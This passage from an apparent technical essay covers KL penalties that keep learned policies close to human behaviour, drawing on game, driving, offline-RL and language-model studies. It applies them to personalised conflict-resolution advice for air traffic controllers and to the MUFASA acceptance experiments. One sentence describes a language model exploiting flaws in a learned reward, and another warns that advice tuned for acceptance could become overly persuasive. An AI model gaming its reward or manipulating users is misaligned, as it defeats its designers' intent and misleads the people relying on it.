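$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(s)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises *J*.

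Suppose a controller can resolve a conflict in three ways, with human probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Her usual solution has a value of 0, and the others have 2 and 4. With β = 2, the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the human probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing these by their sum of 1.75 gives the new policy.

| Policy | Usual solution (value 0) | Second solution (value 2) | Third solution (value 4) | Expected value | KL divergence |
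|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| β = 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.62 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 2.77 | 1.11 |

The first gains require the least divergence per point. Moving from the human model to β = 4 adds 0.40 points and raises the divergence by only 0.05, while moving from β = 2 to β = 1 adds 1.15 points but raises the divergence by 0.86.

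These expected values hold only if the aid picks its advice at random according to the probabilities. With random selection, the controller could get different advice for the same conflict on different days. An aid that always showed the most probable solution would still advise her usual one at β = 4 and β = 2, so its advice would be no better than a copy of her habits. Although the probabilities change smoothly with β, this aid's advice would change abruptly, to the second solution when β fell below about 1.94 and to the third below about 1.24.

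The formula also shows how much of an advantage the penalty gives to a habit. An alternative overtakes the usual action only if its value is higher by more than

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{h(\text{usual})}{h(\text{alternative})}$$

In the earlier example of a late turn worth −7 and an early turn worth −6, the human model gave the early turn a probability of 2%. The late turn's head start is then β × ln 49, or about 3.9 points at β = 1, which outweighs the early turn's one-point advantage. The designer would have to lower β below about 0.26 to make the early turn the likelier choice. This head start is permanent, unlike the one from DQfD's margin loss, and it is larger for habits that the controller follows more consistently.

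The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, as with the weight in Wang and colleagues' system, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Over a whole flight, designers usually apply the penalty at every decision, and Q must then include later penalties as well as later rewards.

### Limits of the penalty

If the human model gives an action a probability of zero, the new policy does too, however good the action is. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come close. An action with a human probability of one in a million has to be worth about 14β points more than the action the controller nearly always takes to match it under the new policy.

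Common mistakes also keep much of their probability. In the example, the controller's usual solution is the worst of the three, yet it still gets more than half the probability at β = 4. The formula treats it the same whether she uses it out of carelessness or because it leaves a safety margin that the reward omits. Designers who distrust their reward because of such omissions may want a large β, but this will preserve her lapses as well as her good judgement.

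KL divergence also doesn't measure how similar actions would seem to a user, because it depends only on the probabilities of their labels. Suppose the controller nearly always turns an aircraft 11–15 degrees right, and the human model gives a probability of 1% each to "16–20 degrees right" and "41–45 degrees left". The penalty is the same for moving probability to either label, although she might barely notice the slightly larger right turn and would probably object to the sharp left one.

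Some researchers swap the two policies and penalise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\parallel\pi)$ instead. This version punishes the learner for neglecting what people do, and has a different solution:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\beta\,h(a\mid s)}{c-Q(s,a)}$$

where *c* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, the three solutions get probabilities of about 0.17, 0.12 and 0.71, so the best one does better than under the original penalty. The swapped penalty can also favour an action that people never take. If the human probabilities were 0.70, 0.30 and zero, it would still give the third solution a probability of 0.68, provided that the learner had tried it and knew its value. In exchange, the learner can never completely drop anything that people do, including their mistakes.

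### Strong and human-like play in games

Games are convenient for testing the penalty because millions of human games are on record and the score is clear. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with networks trained to predict human moves. For chess, they used three existing Maia models, each trained on about 10 million online games by players of a particular strength. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games.

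They then added a search that looks ahead through possible continuations. At each position, the search explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,h(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n_a+1}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of times it has already tried that move and *N* is the total for all moves. The second term favours moves that people are likely to play, and a larger *c* strengthens this pull. Earlier research had shown that a search of this kind approximately solves the swapped version of the KL objective.

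Jacob and colleagues measured how often the program's first choice was the move a human had actually played:

| Players predicted | Human model alone | With search, best setting of *c* | With search, weakest pull tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

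Searching with a moderate penalty for departing from human behaviour made the programs more human-like than imitation alone, and much stronger. With some of the settings that improved prediction, they won more than 90% of their games against the human model. Search probably improves prediction because good players plan ahead, so a program that also plans predicts them better. This fits with the larger gain for stronger chess players.

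This result is encouraging for decision support because it shows that a model can sometimes resemble humans more closely and perform better at the same time. A human model that only maps situations to actions may miss the controller's planning, and adding values could bring its advice closer to what she would do when working well. The gains in prediction are small, though, and even the best chess program failed to predict almost half of the moves. The models also represent groups of players, so the results don't show whether this approach can match one person's style.

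Resembling human play is more valuable when players need to cooperate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and move at the same time, but they can hardly win without supporting each other's moves. Jacob and colleagues used a version without communication, so players have to guess what the others intend. Their program sampled up to 30 likely actions for each player from a human model, then searched for a good combination using the original form of the KL penalty. It could not choose any action missing from the sample, so actions with a low probability under the human model could effectively end up with a probability of zero.

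With a penalty weight of 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the human model and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that model. With a weight of 0.001, it slightly outperformed a search with no penalty on both score and prediction. Two programs trained by RL without such a penalty predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders. The researchers used one direction of KL divergence for Diplomacy and the other for chess and Go, and did not find the choice critical. The choice could matter more for a decision aid meant to find solutions controllers have never used.

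### A tournament against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty from search to training. Its program, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself while the penalty kept its moves near a fixed model of human play. The researchers varied the penalty's weight at random so that Diplodocus learned to play with partners who stick closely to human habits as well as those who mostly pursue a better score. Diplodocus chose its own moves with a very small weight, usually 0.0001, but modelled the other players with weights up to 0.1.

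A decision aid could use the same separation. The value of an early turn depends on what the controller does next, for example on when she sends the aircraft back to its route. The aid could predict those later instructions from her habits while searching more freely for the advice it gives now.

The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An even split of the score would give each player about 14%. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% over 50 games each, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. A program trained without human data averaged 13%. Another, trained to exploit the human model without staying close to it, averaged 23%. The standard errors were about four points, so the difference between this last program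 and Diplodocus could be due to chance, but the results are fairly good evidence that Diplodocus plays better with people than the program trained without human data.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested a program that used imitation only as a starting point, initialising it from human games and then training it without a penalty. It drifted away from human play as training went on, while one version of Diplodocus improved its score and kept predicting human moves well. This supports the earlier argument that later training preserves a style only if the designer includes something to preserve it.

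Three expert players then judged the programs' moves in the tournament games without knowing which program had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring what people want from a program, but the experts were choosing a fellow player rather than an adviser. Someone who likes a predictable ally might still ignore its advice about their own moves.

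### Driving among other drivers

A car also has to behave in ways that others can anticipate. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, combining RL with a term that rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the recorded human actions. This term is ordinary behaviour cloning, so it applies only in recorded situations. A KL penalty also applies in new situations that the learner's own actions lead to, where the model of human behaviour may be unreliable.

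The reward covered only safety, penalising the car for coming within about a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The researchers relied on the imitation term to make the driving natural. They trained each method on the hardest 10% of scenes and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road during a ten-second test.

On the most difficult 1% of scenes, the combined method failed 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the best imitation method and 4.3% for RL alone. Across all scenes, the best imitation method failed slightly less often than the combined one (2.5% against 2.8%), a difference within the variation between training runs. The combined method also covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, while the best imitation method covered 97%. The reward did not include progress, and the imitation term was not enough to make up for this. Adding a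 small reward for progress largely solved the problem without making the car much less safe.

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) used a KL penalty and far less human data. They trained a human model on 30 minutes of driving, then trained a policy in a simulator where it controlled every car. The policy received one point for reaching its destination and a small penalty, in the swapped form, for departing from the human model.

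In 10,000 new scenes, one car controlled by the policy drove among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving. The car collided in 14.7% of cases when its policy was trained with the penalty and 27.3% when it was trained without it. It reached its destination 76% of the time with the penalty, 67% without it, and 44% when the human model controlled the car instead. On the training scenes, the penalty reduced the average deviation from human drivers' paths by about 60% and lowered the share of cars that reached their destinations by about one percentage point.

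This study also shows human errors persisting in the learned policy. Replaying the imperfect records of human actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. The learner corrected most of this, but its off-road rate rose as the researchers increased the weight of the penalty. In the new scenes, the policy trained with the penalty left the road 9.3% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the policy trained without it.

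In a follow-up study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator to train policies on 20 billion simulated steps. They varied the amount of human driving data used for the penalty and compared the policies with SMART, a leading imitation method that they also tested with different amounts of data. The table shows results for one controlled vehicle among replayed human traffic.

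| Method | Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without a penalty | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data was enough for the penalty to cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2% above the researchers' threshold for severe impacts, compared with 23% without the penalty. With ten minutes of data, however, the human model was so poor that the total number of collisions rose. The penalty also increased the off-road rate whatever the amount of data.

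With the penalty, cars also took longer to finish their trips, averaging 64 steps compared with 38 (3.8 seconds) without it, and they kept a greater distance from others and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that RL trains cars to reach the destination as quickly as possible, while people are content to arrive on time. The penalty made the driving much less efficient if speed is the objective. But the reward may have left out courtesy and comfort, in which case the human data supplied something the designers would otherwise have had to specify by hand.

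More human-like driving was not always safer. On a standard measure of realism, RL scored 0.680 without the penalty and 0.725 with it. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but had more collisions. The realism of the penalised policies stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of human data, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the human model.

The replayed vehicles in these driving studies could not react to the car. In the games and driving tests, a policy is human-like if it resembles the recorded behaviour of people, usually a large group. This resemblance does not show whether a particular user would accept a particular piece of advice.

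### Staying near recorded actions

The penalty also helps when a learner has only a fixed set of records. Like the sepsis policies, such a learner can't test the actions it overestimates. Penalising it for departing from the recorded behaviour makes it less likely to choose them.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a very simple remedy called TD3+BC. TD3 is an existing actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to reduce overestimation. "BC" stands for behaviour cloning. The method works with continuous actions, such as an exact heading, and for each recorded situation *s* and action *a* it trains the policy to maximise

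$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

The first part favours actions with a high estimated value, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. The weight λ works in the opposite direction to β, so a larger λ means less imitation. Fujimoto and Gu set it to

$$\lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q(s,a)|}$$

with α = 2.5. Dividing by the average size of Q means that doubling every reward no longer changes the balance between reward and imitation, which removes one of the difficulties in choosing β.

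Squared distance also handles small differences more sensibly than KL divergence over separate labels, because it penalises a 16-degree turn less than a 45-degree turn when the human turned 15 degrees. But it brings back the averaging problem. If half of the recorded turns went left and half right by the same amount, flying straight on has the smallest average penalty. The critic then has to estimate the danger of flying straight on well enough to outweigh that advantage, although the records contain no examples of it. A KL penalty avoids this problem because a human model can give a high probability to both turns and a low one to the course between them.

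Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 sets of records from three simulated robots, with behaviour ranging from random to expert. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, copying mediocre records of a hopping robot scored 30, while TD3+BC scored 99.5. Expert records left little to improve, and copying scored 111.5 and TD3+BC 112.2. Over all 15 sets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979 and copying 595. A more complicated method scored 975 but took over three times as long to train. RL without the imitation term did poorly on nearly all the sets except some of the random ones.

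Changing α from 2 to 3 made no real difference, but values of 1 and 4 reduced performance on some tasks. A more serious weakness was that a policy with a good average could still do very badly in individual runs, which would be hard to accept in a system that advises doctors. All the tested methods for learning from records shared this weakness. These robots had no human habits to preserve, so the results support the penalty as protection against bad estimates but don't test its effect on users.

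Researchers soon adopted TD3+BC as a standard baseline. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced ReBRAC, which extends TD3+BC with design choices from later algorithms. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* still teaches the original TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

### Language models

Developers of language models use the KL penalty on a much larger scale. They first fine-tune a model on answers written by people, which is behaviour cloning with the next fragment of text as the action. They then train it with RL, often on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, described in 2022, it subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the new model gave a fragment of text a higher probability than the fine-tuned model did. The penalty was partly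 meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the learned reward, which is least reliable for text unlike anything people have judged.

Later work suggests that staying close to the starting model also preserves abilities it already had. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that the KL divergence between a model before and after training on a new task predicted how much of its earlier skills it would forget. But DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason through long problems, omits the KL penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point. Omitting it is easier to justify for mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and users don't need to recognise the solution as one they might have chosen.

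## Choosing how far each piece of advice should depart from habit

A policy trained with a KL penalty usually has a fixed balance between habit and value, because the designer chose the penalty's weight before training. Another approach keeps the human model and the optimiser separate. For each conflict, the aid generates several possible advisories, scores each one for efficiency and for resemblance to what the controller would do, and picks one. The designer can change the balance without retraining, and software can check every candidate before the controller sees any of them.

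### Generating and scoring candidates

*Advancing Beyond Conformal Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Control*, which Guleria, Duc-Thinh Pham and Sameer Alam presented at the air transport research conference ICRAT in 2024, describes a method of this kind, and Guleria's thesis gives the formulas. The method starts from the whole manoeuvre that his chain of models predicts the controller would choose, and varies each part of it. It tries headings up to 70 degrees either side of the predicted one, in steps of 10 degrees. It combines these with variations in the other parts, such as when the turn starts and where the aircraft rejoins its route, and discards every combination that doesn't resolve the conflict.

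Combining the 15 values in the heading range with, say, five starting times, five distances off route and three waypoints would give 1,125 manoeuvres to check. Coarse steps keep this number manageable. Round numbers also help because, as Kent and colleagues note, optimised paths often look erratic to controllers and are hard to put into standard radio phrases.

Each remaining manoeuvre *m* gets an optimality score and a conformance score. If $T(m)$ is the time the turned aircraft spends in the sector and $P'$ is the manoeuvre predicted for the controller, the scores are

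$$OS(m)=T(m),\qquad CS(m)=T(m)-T(P')$$

and the total is

$$TS(m)=(1-\alpha)\,OS(m)+\alpha\,CS(m)$$

The balancing factor α ranges from 0 to 1. The program picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total, using α = 0 for the optimal advisory and α = 0.5 for the balanced one. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes the same method but has the program pick the highest total, which is wrong because the scores are travel times, so lower is better.

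As printed, the formulas can't produce a balance. Substituting the two scores into the total gives

$$TS(m)=T(m)-\alpha\,T(P')$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the fastest manoeuvre ranks first for any α. Using the absolute difference in travel time as the conformance score doesn't solve the problem. For manoeuvres faster than the predicted one, the total becomes $(1-2\alpha)\,T(m)+\alpha\,T(P')$. The fastest manoeuvre then ranks first when α is below 0.5, the controller's own ranks first when α is above 0.5, and both tie with everything between them when α is exactly 0.5.

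The program probably did something that the formulas leave out, because Guleria describes the balanced advisory as slower than the optimal one and faster than the conformal one. Controllers also seem to have noticed a difference, because in the survey they liked the optimal advisories less than the balanced ones, which they liked nearly as much as the conformal ones.

Travel time is also a poor measure of resemblance. A left turn and a right turn that take equally long get the same conformance score, although the controller may strongly prefer one. The Fréchet distance, which Guleria used elsewhere in the thesis to compare flight paths, would distinguish the two turns. A designer could also set separate penalties for turning the other aircraft, turning the opposite way and starting at a different time, because a controller may care much more about some of these differences than others.

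### Putting two scores on one scale

Suppose the conformance score is the difference in heading from the controller's usual turn, and three safe advisories are available. The figures are invented.

| Advisory | Extra flying time | Difference from her usual heading |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 6 minutes | 0 degrees |
| Balanced | 3 minutes | 10 degrees |
| Optimal | 1 minute | 25 degrees |

With α at 0.5, the totals are 3, 6.5 and 13, and the aid picks the conformal advisory because its total is lowest. If the designer measures time in seconds instead, the totals become 180, 95 and 42.5, and the aid picks the optimal advisory. The change of units alone moves the advice from one extreme to the other, even though the weighting is still equal.

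A common remedy is to rescale each score to run from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst. The time scores become 1, 0.4 and 0, and the heading scores become 0, 0.4 and 1. The balanced advisory now has the best total, at 0.4 compared with 0.5 for each of the others.

But rescaling makes the result depend on which candidates are in the list. Suppose the list also had a fourth advisory that takes six extra minutes and differs from the controller's usual heading by 70 degrees. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the heading scale, so the balanced advisory's heading score falls to 0.14 and the optimal one's to 0.36. The optimal advisory now wins, with a total of 0.18 against the balanced one's 0.27. A search as wide as Guleria's could easily include a candidate like this.

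Fixing an exchange rate in advance is safer. If the designer decides that a ten-degree departure must save at least two minutes to be worth making, the original three advisories score 6, 5 and 6. The balanced one wins with the lowest score, and still wins when the fourth is added. The KL penalty can also serve as an exchange rate. Ranking candidates by $Q+\beta\ln h$, where *h* is the human model's probability for each one, gives the same order as the best policy in the previous section.

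### When the middle is unsafe

Averaging the controller's answer with the optimiser's would avoid the search, but a left turn and a right turn can average to a collision course, as in the earlier example. The range of unsafe turns between two safe ones can be wide. If two aircraft at the same speed are 40 miles apart and on course to collide, the formula for the closest point of approach shows that turning one of them by 20 degrees in either direction makes them pass 6.9 miles apart. A 10-degree turn gives only 3.5 miles, below the five-mile minimum in Guleria's simulation.

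If the controller would turn 20 degrees left and the optimiser 20 degrees right, all the ten-degree steps between them are unsafe. Guleria's filter would remove them, so a compromise would have to come from another part of the manoeuvre. The aid could keep the controller's left turn and save time by sending the aircraft back to its route sooner, which she would probably recognise as an improved version of her own solution.

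### Counting the chance of acceptance

The scores so far treat conformance as valuable in itself. If its main purpose is to get advice accepted, the designer can put the probability of acceptance into the calculation directly. For an advisory that the controller accepts with probability *p*, that saves *g* if she follows it, and that costs *c* if she rejects it, the expected gain is

$$E=p\,g-(1-p)\,c$$

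This assumes that she uses her usual solution if she rejects the advisory, so *g* is the saving compared with that solution. In the table, the balanced advisory saves three minutes and the optimal one saves five.

Suppose she would accept the balanced advisory 85% of the time and the optimal one 45% of the time, and that rejections have no downside. The balanced advisory then saves an expected 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 minutes, and the optimal one 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 minutes. The aid should give the balanced advisory, even though the optimal one saves more when followed. The optimal advisory becomes the better choice once she accepts it more than 51% of the time, because 0.51 × 5 is also 2.55.

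According to the survey, a controller who rejects an advisory has spent effort assessing it and must still resolve the conflict herself. If each rejection is counted as equivalent to one extra minute of flying time, the expected gains fall to 2.40 and 1.70, and the optimal advisory needs an acceptance rate of about 57% for the two gains to be equal. The burden of a rejection is likely to be greater when she is busy, which is a reason to keep advisories closer to her habits in heavy traffic.

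Giving no advice has an expected gain of zero, so under this rule the aid should show an advisory only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If *c* is one minute, advice that saves half a minute needs an acceptance rate above 67%. Purely conformal advice saves no flying time, so it cannot meet this threshold unless the designer also counts the thinking it spares the user.

Acceptance probabilities are hard to estimate. If the controller has accepted 9 of 20 optimal advisories, the estimate is 45% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 51%. Reducing the standard error to three points would take about 275 optimal advisories, and an aid that has switched to balanced advice will stop issuing them.

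Multiplying an average saving by an average acceptance rate can also give the wrong expected gain. Suppose half of the optimal advisories save nine minutes and half save one, for an average of five. The controller accepts 10% of the large savings, which involve unfamiliar manoeuvres, and 80% of the small ones. Her overall acceptance rate is still 45%, but the expected gain is 0.85 minutes per advisory, whereas multiplying the averages gives 2.25. The aid therefore needs to estimate acceptance for each kind of advisory. It should also count adjustments separately, since a controller who changes the advice may keep some of the saving.

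I think the most serious objection is that a rejection may reveal a flaw in the aid. If controllers keep rejecting a manoeuvre because it leaves no room for a slow pilot, the estimated saving is wrong, and the aid shouldn't just look for a version they will accept. If controllers instead accept almost everything, the rule favours whichever advisory has the highest estimated saving, and nobody catches the errors in the estimates. The survey warns that systems built for high acceptance could become too persuasive and lead people into bad or dangerous decisions.

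### Thresholds, rankings and choices

Under a threshold rule, the aid recommends the controller's usual solution unless another would save more than a set amount of time, such as two minutes. The rule doesn't need an estimate of whether she will accept the advice, and it is easy to explain to her. She can expect any unfamiliar advice to save a substantial amount of time. Unlike the KL penalty, the rule requires the same saving to override a weak habit as a strong one.

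The threshold rejects small savings, which can add up. If a safe alternative would save 1.5 minutes in each of 100 conflicts, the aid misses 150 minutes of savings. But the threshold also prevents some departures that look worthwhile only because their savings are overestimated. If an alternative saves nothing and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one minute, it will appear to save more than two minutes about 2% of the time. If the aid searches 50 such alternatives and their errors are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one will pass. Real errors would be correlated, which would lower that chance, but a threshold that works for one alternative may still be far too low for a large search.

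*Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) uses a fixed ranking instead of weighing costs and benefits. Its algorithm checks types of manoeuvre in order of intrusiveness, from changing speed to diverting the aircraft, and returns the least intrusive one that works. Intrusiveness means how much the manoeuvre changes the shape of the planned path, not how much it departs from a controller's habits. But a designer could rank solutions by conformance instead, so that the aid departs from the controller's usual solution only when that solution is unsafe. Such an aid would be very predictable, but it would never improve on a safe but wasteful habit.

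The aid can also show both the usual solution and the optimised one, with the saving next to each, and let the controller choose. It then doesn't have to predict what she will accept, and her choices are useful data about her preferences. However, she has to take time to compare the options, as CORA's testers did. Suppose she picks the optimised solution 60% of the time when she sees both. The expected saving is then three minutes, compared with 2.55 from showing only the balanced advisory, so showing both is better if the effort of comparing them is equivalent to less than 0.45 minutes.

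The interface in Guleria's experiment let controllers display and rank the conformal, balanced and optimal solutions, and they could pause the traffic while they did so. This was useful for learning their preferences, but it doesn't show that offering three options would be practical when traffic keeps moving.

### Letting the controller set a preference

MAHALO's design guidelines recommend that systems optimise while considering the individual. One way to do this is the project's idea of letting each controller set her preferred separation while the system optimises everything else. The system then doesn't have to infer her preference from a few dozen decisions. Separation is a sensible place to start because, according to the survey, controllers accepted MAHALO's optimal advisories less often when their preferred separation was further from the advised one.

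In the earlier example of two aircraft 50 miles apart, a turn of about 15 degrees made them pass 6.6 miles apart. Passing ten miles apart would require about 23 degrees. If the aircraft returns to its route at the same angle and the detour replaces 40 miles of the original route, the smaller turn adds about 1.5 miles and the larger one about 3.5. The controller's preference for ten miles therefore adds about two miles of flying. The aid could show her this figure when she chooses the setting, and still find the best aircraft to turn and the best time to do it.

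Some settings are less easy to understand. In *Disjunctive linear separation conditions and mixed-integer formulations for aircraft conflict resolution* (2019), the user sets a weight *w* that determines the trade-off between turning aircraft and changing their speed. For an aircraft flying at *q* times its planned speed and turning by an angle θ, the optimiser tries to minimise

$$w\,(q\sin\theta)^2+(1-w)\,(1-q\cos\theta)^2$$

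summed over all the aircraft. A higher *w* penalises turns more heavily. The researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on four simulated traffic problems and confirmed that the weight controlled the trade-off. But suppose a ten-degree turn and a 10% reduction in speed would each resolve a conflict. The optimiser prefers the turn only if *w* is below about 0.24. A controller who chose 0.5 to express no preference would get the speed change. She would find it much easier to set a distance in miles, or to choose between examples.

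A single setting may also not suit every situation. A controller might want ten miles between aircraft when the sector is quiet and accept six when it is full, or want more room when one of them is climbing. If she keeps adjusting the advice in the same way, the system could suggest a new setting, which she could refuse.

### Limits that no preference may override

In a weighted sum, a large enough advantage on one score can outweigh a shortfall on another. This is acceptable for miles and familiarity, but not for the minimum separation. The aid should therefore remove unsafe candidates before scoring the rest, as Guleria's program does. If the controller's usual solution is unsafe, the aid should not advise it, however strong her habit. Her separation setting should let her require more than the legal minimum, but never less. The aid could treat binding agreements with neighbouring sectors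 as limits of the same kind.

The check has to cover more than the expected flight path. It should include tests like Mallard's, which could catch plans like Falcon's that depend on a later instruction. The aid should apply these tests before considering efficiency or preference, because a search for the shortest route tends to find solutions that only just pass a simple check.

Advice can also expire while the controller is considering it. The survey notes that conflicts change over time, while current methods of personalised conflict resolution typically produce static solutions. If one of two aircraft turns 15 degrees when they are 50 miles apart, they pass 6.5 miles from each other, but if the controller waits until they are 35 miles apart, the same turn gives only 4.6 miles. At 480 knots on courses crossing at a right angle, the aircraft close those 15 miles in about 80 seconds. The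 aid needs to keep running the check while she decides, and withdraw the advice when it no longer passes.

The controller's decision also affects the next conflict. *Plan-and-Avoid* updates its prediction of the traffic after each advisory it selects, because one aircraft's new path can create or remove conflicts with others. A decision aid would have to wait for the controller's instruction before updating its prediction, since she may have rejected the advice. If no manoeuvre works within the time available, *Plan-and-Avoid* marks the conflict as unresolved. A decision aid should do the same and alert the controller, even if the human model predicts with high confidence what she would normally do.

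Keeping these limits separate from the human model could make a personalised system easier to approve. Certifiers could examine one set of safety checks for all controllers, even if each controller's model differs and keeps learning. They would still have to test how people use the advice, because suggesting a manoeuvre that is safe on its own can distract the controller from a more urgent conflict elsewhere.

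## Whether people accept advice that resembles their own decisions

The acceptance rates of 85% and 45% in the earlier calculation were invented. Real figures come from a handful of simulator experiments with air traffic controllers, most of them by the same small group of researchers. The first experiment gave the clearest result, and the later ones complicate it.

### The MUFASA experiment

MUFASA, the European project that preceded MAHALO, tested whether controllers would take advice from software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such software existed, so Westin and his co-authors used disguised replays of the controllers' own solutions.

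Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first worked without an aid. The simulator ran at four times real speed, and each run lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict among other traffic. The researchers designed four scenarios and made four versions of each by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints, so that controllers met the same conflict several times without noticing.

Two weeks after these recordings, the same controllers returned and worked through the scenarios with a decision aid. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's solution that moved a different aircraft, turned the same aircraft the other way, or used a different kind of instruction, such as a speed change. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and rated their agreement with it after the run. They said afterwards that they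 had not recognised their own solutions.

| Average response | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standardised, overall average 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. The counts behind the percentages are puzzling, because the procedure implies 256 advisories and Westin reports 512. However, the effect on acceptance is large, and the other two measures are consistent with it.

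Solution quality may explain some of the 18-point difference in acceptance. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of each conflict made some solutions arguably better than others, for instance by keeping the aircraft closer to its route. If most controllers found the better solution, the researchers had to take the contrasting one from the minority who had not. A controller might then reject a colleague's solution because it was worse rather than because it was unfamiliar. Matching the advisories on extra distance would have separated the two explanations.

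The amount of traffic seemed to matter almost as much as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in the busy scenarios and 57.0% in the quieter ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. If he is right, some of the acceptances reflect haste more than approval. The busy scenarios also contained different conflicts, however, so traffic may not fully explain the difference.

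MUFASA also did not test how people respond to optimised advice, such as a solution that saves several miles. The unfamiliar solutions came from other controllers, so the result shows only that people favour their own solutions over a colleague's.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions. Westin looked into whether they did so because they were inconsistent, distrusted automation, or did not understand the advice.

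Controllers' inconsistency probably explains many of the rejections. Westin analysed the solutions that controllers had produced without an aid and found that they tended to repeat their broad choices, such as which aircraft to put behind the other and whether to move one aircraft or both, but were much less consistent about whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. A replay copies all these details. Suppose a controller always puts B behind A, but sometimes with a turn of 15 degrees and sometimes with one of 35. She may find a replay of the 35-degree turn excessive, and in MUFASA she could get a smaller turn only by rejecting the advice, because she could not adjust it.

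To test for distrust of automation, Westin told five experienced Swedish controllers that some advisories came from a human controller and others from software. They accepted 19 of 20, which left too few rejections to compare the two sources. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group tended to rate the "human" solutions as more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. This suggests that how similar a solution seems to a controller's own may depend partly on who supposedly proposed it, but five people are too few to establish that.

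In the study of understanding, participants accepted 77.8% of conformal advisories and 66.7% of non-conformal ones, figures that are often quoted. The participants were nine Swedish trainees with a year of on-the-job training left. Each received four advisories, so the percentages represent 14 of 18 and 12 of 18. The difference was not statistically significant, and its standard error is about 15 percentage points if the responses are treated as independent. On the same assumption, a study would need about 100 advisories of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as MUFASA's. The result is compatible with MUFASA's but adds very little evidence.

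Westin also compared two versions of the solution space diagram with these trainees. The simpler one showed safe and unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and the fuller one showed them for all the speeds the aircraft could fly. Acceptance was 72.2% with both. The trainees tended to use speed changes more with the fuller diagram, though this difference was also not statistically significant. The researchers had recorded each trainee's solutions with the simpler diagram, so the "conformal" advice may not have matched what the trainee would have done with the fuller one. If so, a designer who changes the display may have to collect new decisions before the human model is accurate again.

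### MAHALO's mixed results

MAHALO compared personal advice with an optimiser's advice, which MUFASA had not done. Two of the 34 controllers had faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy, with an average of 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with an average of 17. Several weeks after recording their own solutions, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and advised a heading change when it detected a conflict.

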